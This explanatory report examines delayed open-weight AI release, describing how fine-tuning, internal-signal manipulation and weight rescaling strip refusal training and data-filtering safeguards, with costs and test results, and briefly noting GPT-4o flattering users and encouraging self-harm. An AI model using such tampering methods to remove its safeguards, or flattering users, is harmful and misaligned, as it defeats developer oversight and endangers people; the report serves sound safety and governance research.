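# Delayed open-weight release and the loss of deployment-time safeguards

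## What protects a hosted AI model, and what remains once its weights are published

Delayed open-weight release means offering an AI model first as a hosted service and publishing its weights days, weeks or months later. While the developer hosts the model, it can filter requests, watch for misuse and block abusers. After publication, anyone can run a private copy without most of those protections. The value of these protections therefore depends a good deal on how long the delay lasted and what people did during it.

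### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. They determine what the model outputs in response to an input, such as a user's question, according to a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and change it.

Users reach a closed model only through a website, app, or API (a channel through which other programs send requests) that its developer controls, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, users download the weights. Such a release provides less than "open source" normally means, because developers usually withhold the training data and often the training code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about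 training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access, from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights, and then to weights with data and code. In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps, for example from vetted users to the public service to published weights.

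Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a relatively small amount of data. It adjusts weights that already work, so it takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. People use it to teach a model a neglected language or the conventions of medical notes. They can also use it to remove behaviour that the developer deliberately trained into the model.

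### The protections one by one

Service-level safeguards run outside a hosted model, on computers the developer controls. Filters inspect each request before the model receives it and each answer before the user sees it. Developers also monitor for patterns across many requests. Identity checks take place before a customer gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from August 2026. The developer can also close the account of a customer who turns out to be dangerous, and fix or withdraw a model that turns out to be faulty.

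Training builds in-weights safeguards into the model itself. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In data filtering, the developer removes texts on a dangerous subject before training begins, so the model learns little about it.

| Protection | Where it operates | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Developer's servers | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy chooses to install them |
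| Monitoring | Developer's servers | Gone for private copies |
| Identity checks | Sign-up for the service | Gone |
| Account bans | Developer's account system | Gone; a private copy needs no account |
| Later fixes | Developer's servers | Optional; users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Developer's servers | Gone; closing the download page only slows the spread |
| Refusal training | Inside the weights | Present at first, but removable |
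| Filtering of training data | Before training, with its effect inside the weights | Present, and harder to reverse |

Developers sometimes publish filters alongside the weights. Anyone who runs a copy of the model can switch these filters off, but they are still useful. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends them to guard against accidental harm and unsophisticated abusers, and as ready-made components for companies to use in products built on the model.

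Safeguards inside the weights differ in tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes someone who holds the weights to undo them. Refusal training generally has little, because a modest amount of fine-tuning can reverse it. Data filtering is more resistant, because an abuser has to supply the missing knowledge rather than unlock it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. The practical aim is therefore to make undoing them laborious.

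### One request, by two routes

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a hospital's network. If the model is especially good at hacking, the developer may first verify the customer's identity. An input filter then screens the request and may block it. If the request passes, the model should decline because of its refusal training. If the model answers anyway, an output filter checks the answer. Monitoring may connect the request with earlier ones from the same account, and staff can close that account. Afterwards the developer can find out which safeguard failed and fix it for every user at once.

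Now suppose the same person has downloaded a model of equal ability. There is no sign-up, log or account to close, and no filter unless the person installs one. The remaining safeguards are the refusal training and any gaps that data filtering left in the model's knowledge. The person may not have to remove the refusals themselves, because once one skilled person has done it, any number of unskilled people can download the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

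AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely hindered testers who ran recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, even though nobody had altered the models to remove those safeguards. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the refusals did not delay the testers for long.

OpenAI (2024) reported working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The company argued that if the weights had been public, those groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is hard to fault because a ban works only on users who depend on the provider for access.

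Hardware puts some limit on private use. The largest models need equipment that few people own, so their users tend to rent it from commercial data centres. NTIA noted that a model's size and use therefore affect how well legal measures such as take-down requests work. Small models run on ordinary machines, so their users don't need a data centre where such measures could be applied.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

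Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, OpenAI could not have reverted the copies people had downloaded. It could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

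A hosting site can delete its copy of the weights, which deters casual users, but copies on private disks remain, and their owners can share them again elsewhere. Some releases never depended on a hosting site. For example, the French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Both sides of the debate over open-weight models agree that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on these models, concedes both points. More than two hundred organisations signed it in July 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign, and a few days later he gave the same facts as a reason for concern.

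### Hosted protection also fails

None of this makes a hosted model safe. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models through an API, which researchers have used to weaken refusals. People also misuse hosted models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) reports the disclosure that someone had used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

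Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, which would expose the public to all the risks of an open release without the preparation for one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

A hosted model has imperfect protection, while a model with published weights has almost none. Someone who tricks a hosted model gets some answers but leaves a record, and the provider may close the gap the next day. If someone strips the refusals from a downloaded model, the altered model keeps working and other people can copy it.

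### What open weights are good for

The case for publishing is strong, and its critics grant most of it. Amodei himself calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

The clearest benefit of open weights is privacy, because a hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines and send no data to anyone. Open-weight models can also cost less. In AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Most office work does not need the strongest model. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds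 of AI systems.

Open weights also allow uses that no large company would bother to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. A provider also cannot change a downloaded model, raise its price or shut it off, so fewer people depend on the decisions of a handful of companies.

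The signatories of the July letter go further and argue that openness makes AI safer, because more people can find flaws and because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to make AI less safe. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy. The effect probably differs by field. Defenders can patch software in days if they know about the flaw, which is one reason time matters so much in the cyber cases.

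### Release delay and capability lag

The release delay is the time between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights. The developer chooses the delay for each model. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, for instance, it said the weights would follow in about two weeks, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported at the time.

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. It depends on how fast rival developers catch up, not on anyone's choice, and it exists even when the closed model's developer never publishes anything. On hacking tasks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

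In a hypothetical example, a closed model learns to find a certain kind of software flaw in January. In June, another company launches a hosted model that can do the same, and it publishes the weights two weeks later. The release delay is the two weeks between launch and publication. The capability lag is the five and a half months from when the closed model gained the ability to when the weights were published, so it includes the release delay.

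Preparation time is the part of either period that defenders can use before the capability is available without safeguards. It may be much shorter than the period itself, because defenders gain little from the wait if they have no access to the hosted model or do not know what it can do.

The lag also affects a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. If an equally capable open-weight model is already in circulation, holding back another one prevents little. But Bengio and colleagues point out that many small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

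### The argument for caring about the delay

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Service-level safeguards work only where the developer controls access to the model.
2. People who hold the weights can remove most in-weights safeguards for a small fraction of what the model cost to train.
3. Nobody can recall published weights.
4. So the full set of safeguards stands between a determined abuser and the model only during the release delay.
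5. After that, the delay has lasting value only through what people did with it: defenders repaired their systems, or the developer learned something that changed the release.
6. The delay prevents less harm if an equally capable open-weight model is already available.
7. The length of the delay, and the use people make of it, therefore largely decide how much the hosted safeguards were worth.

The fourth step concerns determined abusers, the few people who will look for a way around the remaining safeguards. Many others will keep using the hosted service after publication or will run the downloaded model unmodified, and for them those safeguards still do some good. Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, or that they cannot undo publication. How easily an abuser can remove a safeguard from the weights is an empirical question, and the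 answer depends on how the developer built the safeguard.

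## Why refusal training can be undone: tests on 21 open models

A modest amount of fine-tuning can reverse refusal training because refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge without removing that knowledge. The main evidence comes from *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one of the nine produced detailed answers to harmful requests and lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth.

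### Refusals sit on top of knowledge

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, which uses far less data, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline harmful requests. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock has usually still learned from texts about lock-picking.

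Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how little information it takes to adapt a model after pre-training. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when the program can use the model's weights. In symbols:

C(T at score δ | θ) = the smallest length of P for which P, using the weights θ, scores at least δ on T

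Nobody can compute the minimum program length exactly, so the researchers built working programs and treated their lengths as upper limits. They tested three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on mathematics, translation and instruction-following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. That is about the size of a small photograph, while the weights of such models take up gigabytes. The study did not cover refusals, but training a model to refuse, or to stop refusing, is also a way of adapting a pre-trained model.

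Critics of this view point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with extensive post-training, which suggests that post-training teaches the model something new. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do find that post-training matters. Before it, getting the best performance out of a model often took a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and afterwards a far shorter one was enough. This is a problem for safeguards, because someone who removes the refusals keeps the benefit of the developer's other work to make the model's abilities easy to use.

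### Why undoing them costs so little

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on the amounts of training data. A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, so they use compression to measure how well a model fits each dataset it was trained on. They derive that when a small amount of new training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pre-training used *k* times as much data as safety training, the effects of safety training wear off roughly *k* times as fast as those of pre-training. In practice, *k* can span several orders of magnitude.

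They compare pre-training to a stiff spring and safety training to a weak one joined to it end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the weak spring stretches much further.

The derivation treats the datasets as separate and independent, which real training data are not, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its exact size. Experiments by Ji and colleagues fit the pattern, with trained-in behaviour breaking down quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its pre-trained state. The effect was stronger in larger models. More safety training of the same kind may not help much. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which reviews this work, models given more safety training behaved better initially but deteriorated faster under harmful training.

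Building a large model seems to cost tens of thousands of times as much as removing its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a governance paper, cites an earlier experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of training Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences, at about $10 million. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of model.

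The forum post also points out that the cost of training limits what any safeguard can achieve. If removing a safeguard cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch, an abuser with the money would train one instead. This limit is falling as training gets cheaper. If hardware and training methods keep improving at the rates the post assumes, training a model like Evo 2 would cost less than $100,000 in about four years. With hardware improvements alone, that would take more than a decade.

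The size of the largest open-weight models offers some protection for now. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk of modification to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Z.ai, which publishes such models, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Size offers less protection once a well-resourced group shares its altered copy. The forum post also expects expertise to become less of a barrier, because AI agents are getting better at this sort of engineering.

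### Why earlier results were hard to compare

Researchers had known for years that refusals were fragile. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the first few words of a model's answer, which helped explain why so little further training could reverse it. TamperBench adds a common test for many models, including some that researchers had hardened, and checks whether each model is still capable after tampering.

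Before that, each team that proposed a defence tended to choose its own form of tampering and its own measures of harm and ability. Hossain and colleagues compared four well-known defences and found that their developers had not used a common evaluation. A defence could therefore look strong because its designers had tested it against weak tampering.

Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report that a model withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Casper also worked on TamperBench, so the two papers are not fully independent, but this comparison draws on more than a dozen studies by other groups.

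### What TamperBench tested

The 21 models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral AI's Mistral families. Some had only been pre-trained, while others had also been post-trained. Other researchers had made five of them by hardening one Llama model with different defences.

Of the nine kinds of tampering, two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, to represent a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six were deliberate attempts to train the refusals away. The last changed the model's internal signals while it was running, without changing its weights. For each kind of training, the team tried dozens of variations on every model and kept the most damaging one that met their condition on ability. An abuser could do the same, so testing only one variation would have made the safeguards look stronger than they are.

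The researchers measured the loss of safeguards with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. To measure ability, they used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in fourteen subjects with ten options per question. They discarded any result in which the exam score had fallen by more than a tenth from the original model's.

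The second measure matters because tampering can severely damage a model's abilities. When the team aimed only for harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. The model had stopped refusing, but it would have been a poor assistant even for harmful tasks.

### What happened to the models

After the most damaging tampering that met the ability condition, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. One type of malicious training was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so an abuser would not need to find a rare technique.

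Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. A company that adapts a model to its own documents can weaken the refusals without meaning to, and may not notice unless it tests for this.

The final scores do not show how much of the harmfulness came from tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering, so there was less refusal to remove. Small models tended to finish lower, but the smallest Qwen model did so mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. After tampering, it refused about as rarely as a Qwen model more than ten times its size, so its lower score does not indicate greater resistance.

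Post-training had opposite effects in the Qwen and Llama families. After tampering, Qwen models with post-training were somewhat less harmful than those without it. At 4 billion parameters, average harmfulness scores under malicious tampering were 0.76 with post-training and 0.84 without. Llama models with post-training were slightly more harmful, and much more harmful at the smallest size. At 8 billion parameters, both Llama versions refused about a tenth of harmful requests after tampering, but the one with post-training gave better answers to the rest, which fits the point that people who tamper with a model inherit the developer's work.

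Much larger models did not appear safer in preliminary tests. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller version. The tests covered only these two large models and one or two kinds of tampering, and both models are far smaller than the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

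### Which defences held up

TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training to teach the model to withstand it, did best of the five hardened versions. It cut the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious tampering, the model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the unhardened version. But TAR also lowered the model's exam score before any tampering, from about 45% to 18%, where random guessing would give about 10%. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

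CRL, which trains a model to group harmful requests together internally, kept the model's exam score at about 45%. It reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against deliberate tampering. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full range of tampering without ruining the model. Some did well against much weaker tampering. One defence, after the team adjusted it, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score under weak tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could therefore still be worth having against accidents and half-hearted attempts.

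*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) was more optimistic about TAR, presenting it as the first method to prove robust under the tests its developers considered. But they had aimed TAR mainly at suppressing knowledge useful for weapons, and had reported only marginal gains for refusals, the behavior TamperBench measures.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR on its main purpose. The defence had reduced a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. When the researchers repeated the developers' own tests a few times, chance variation between runs was enough to bring the score back above 60%, close to its original level. The score also largely recovered after further training on data containing none of the supposedly erased material,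 so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

The same study criticises the developers for reporting an average over 28 forms of tampering, most of them variations on a single approach. An average is a poor guide to security because an abuser needs only one approach that works.

### What a harmfulness score measures

Qi and colleagues compare a safeguard to a burglar-resistant safe. One standard rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for fifteen minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools, and it doesn't depend on what is inside the safe. Tampering tests likewise measure how much effort a safeguard can withstand, and their results hold only for the methods the testers tried.

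Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although they are unsure how hard it would be for an abuser to obtain suitable training data. On those figures, refusal training adds very little preparation time for an abuser once the weights are public. The largest models would take longer, but nobody has published a good measurement of how the effort grows with model size, according to the forum post.

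A high score on StrongREJECT does not show that the modified model could help someone cause real harm. The grader judges whether an answer is specific and convincing, but nobody tests the instructions. A fluent answer may be wrong, or may repeat what any search engine would find. Models with 8 billion parameters know much less than the leading models, so removing their refusals may release little dangerous information. The loss matters more in stronger models, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous capability in larger models than in smaller ones.

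Experts need a different kind of test to find out whether a modified model is dangerous, one that measures its hazardous abilities directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for analysing the harms of open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI did such an analysis of gpt-oss before publishing the weights. TamperBench also leaves out models whose developers filtered dangerous material from the training data.

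## Safeguards meant to survive release: the Deep Ignorance experiment

The most durable safeguard researchers have found for published weights is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. An abuser then has to teach the model the missing subject. If that were hard enough, the protection would survive publication, and the release delay would matter much less. In the main experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtered models withstood more than ten times as much harmful training as models with safeguards added afterwards. But the computing needed to reverse the filter's effect probably costs less than $100, and a paper from October 2026 disputes how much of the resistance came from filtering.

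### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained several language models of the same design from scratch. For some of the models, they removed texts on hazardous biology from the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words).

The team targeted "proxy" knowledge rather than instructions for making weapons. Proxy knowledge consists of expert facts about virology and genetics that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. A public benchmark called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for it with multiple-choice questions.

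Filtering had two stages. A language model first compiled a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained few enough of these terms to pass without further checks. A small classifier then sorted the rest by whether they were about hazardous biology or only shared some of its vocabulary. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

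For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list had flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of pre-training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. For a milder version, the team used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of documents there. In both versions, the team chose to lose many harmless texts rather than let dangerous ones through.

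Deep Ignorance compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one and with models protected after pre-training. The main method of protecting them was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

A model could score 46% on the benchmark by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The team therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

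### What the filtered models withstood

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the models with circuit breaking. So before any tampering, filtering was about as good as the best existing method.

Filtering outperformed the other safeguards once the team started fine-tuning the models. They trained the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps, more than in any earlier study they reviewed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while the other safeguards failed far sooner. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was harmless and unrelated to biology. The same training left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, so ordinary adaptation is unlikely to undo the effect of filtering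 by accident.

Filtering did not visibly reduce the models' ordinary abilities, which the team measured with exam questions in 53 other subjects and with tests of common sense and reading. But the models were modest. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP, and did not train any of them to hold a conversation. The results therefore don't show how the same filter would affect a leading model.

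The team also mixed false biology texts into the training data, hoping that false information would protect a model better than missing information. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

AISI rates training-data curation and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. It describes these ratings as best guesses, and its staff co-wrote the Deep Ignorance study, but it also cites work by Anthropic that reached a similar result.

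### The alternative: training a finished model to resist

Pre-training is the most expensive part of building a model, so developers would prefer a safeguard they could add at the end. Tamper-resistant training is meant to provide one. TAR, the method that did best in TamperBench, first suppresses the dangerous knowledge in a finished model, then trains the model against simulated tampering.

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers originally claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later revision of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims hundreds of steps. In the developers' tests on hazardous biology, the TAR model scored 35% on average after tampering, while models with other defences scored between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered scores in other subjects by about 11 percentage points on average.

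Outside testers got much worse results. Besides TAR, Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. However, the developers' test always used the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the defence failed in some runs.

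O'Brien and colleagues did not compare filtering with TAR because TAR required a lot of compute and was hard to run reliably. TAR has performed poorly elsewhere, so leaving it out probably did not make filtering look better than it should.

### A filtered model can still read

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

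How much this matters depends on who is searching. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with web access would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

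A hosted service could benefit from the same property by connecting a filtered model to a specialist database for trusted users only. Everyone else would get a model without the knowledge. This would suit a staged release, although the control would again depend on who runs the service.

An abuser can also manipulate prompts or the model's internal signals, which *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues can take far fewer resources than fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, interfering with the internal signals was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the second test.

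### The October 2026 challenge

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenged the reasoning behind filtering. Rosati had led the development of RepNoise.

The case for filtering rests on the intuition that a model must be slow to relearn dangerous texts if its weights contain nothing from them. Rosati and colleagues state this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When a developer removes a whole collection of harmful texts, the mutual information between the weights and that particular collection is zero. Rosati and colleagues prove that zero mutual information does not guarantee that relearning takes at least some minimum number of steps.

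One reason is that different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, gives the same output with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 as with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. But training adjusts each weight separately, and a small change to *b* has ten times as much effect when *a* is 10. In a small training step, the model's behaviour changes in proportion to *a*² + *b*². That sum is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the second initially learns about fifty times as fast.

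Any guarantee based only on information would have to promise the same resistance for both versions, because they contain the same information. It can therefore promise no more than the faster one delivers:

guaranteed number of steps ≤ steps needed by the fastest equivalent version of the model

Relearning may take only one training step. Take the tiny model again, with inputs of 1 or −1, and suppose the forbidden skill is to repeat the input. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer, but a single training step of the right size changes *a* to 1, and the model then performs perfectly. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, the output is also always 0 and just as uninformative, but the model can never relearn the skill through ordinary training. Each weight has an effect only when the other is not zero, so training changes neither.

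The other reason is that a filtered model still learns general biology and chemistry, and how to read scientific papers, from the permitted texts. This knowledge makes the removed material easier to learn.

### Re-testing the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues applied the first point to the published models from *Deep Ignorance*. They multiplied some weights by a constant and divided matching weights by the same constant, which left each model's answers unchanged. This took one pass through the weights and no training. They made the strictly filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on WMDP questions, holding out 100 questions for testing. The results are averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives medians.

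| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, speeded up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, the sped-up filtered model matched the unfiltered one. The slowed-down unfiltered model learned more slowly than the published filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous texts. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original results were an artefact of how the weights were arranged, and that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect".

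The proof is sound, but the experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. It ran for 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original, and used exam questions instead of scientific text. It also used the full set of 1,273 questions, including those a model can answer from the options alone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how to take the test. The published filtered model finished at 45% on new questions, about the score from always picking the longest answer.

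On those new questions, the sped-up filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by six points, but with only 100 questions and three runs, that gap may be due to chance. More seriously, the team never sped up the unfiltered model. If the fastest equivalent version is what counts, as they argue, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. They also used a plain training procedure with a fixed step size, and they acknowledge that the mathematics would differ for other procedures, some of which adapt the step size during training.

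Elsewhere the paper is more careful. It limits the finding on these models to its own runs and training budget, and says that filtering can still slow an abuser down. Rescaling had a larger effect in another test, on a tiny model from which two news topics had been removed. It cut the number of steps needed to relearn them from 280 to 25, though in a single run.

Removing dangerous texts therefore does not prove that a model will resist tampering. Developers need evidence from tests that give an abuser the most favourable starting point, and *Deep Ignorance* did not include such tests.

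### What it costs to reverse a filter

Even if the original figures are correct, reversing the filter costs little. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, because someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost around $50, and that reversing the filter would cost under $100.

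This assumes that the abuser already has suitable texts, and getting them may be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to build, even though they cover only fairly harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training data could cost an abuser tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has established how good the data would need to be, so this obstacle could be much smaller.

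For some models it hardly exists. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models and have preferred filtering as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data.

The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins barely changed. Training the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which are public, reversed the loss. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.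 None of the tests measured whether a restored model could help someone cause harm.

The protein models mostly needed examples from a particular family of viruses to perform well on it, and learned little about it from other families. This supports controlling the data as well as the model, since restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could make a filter harder to reverse.

Developers may also be able to strengthen filtering by combining it with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary pre-training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical texts they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text they had to train the model on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

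At about 1 billion parameters, this took 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and 2.1 million with suppression, about twenty times as many. The ratio was only three in their smallest model, so the advantage may grow with size, though they have not tested larger models. Still, 2.1 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pre-training data.

The figure for filtering alone is also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the gap is probably due to the two studies measuring different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, whereas answering expert questions requires knowing specific facts.

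### Why filtering suits facts better than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of training documents. Few texts report the result of a particular virology experiment, and a model trained without them is unlikely to work it out. General tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, don't require precise knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones.

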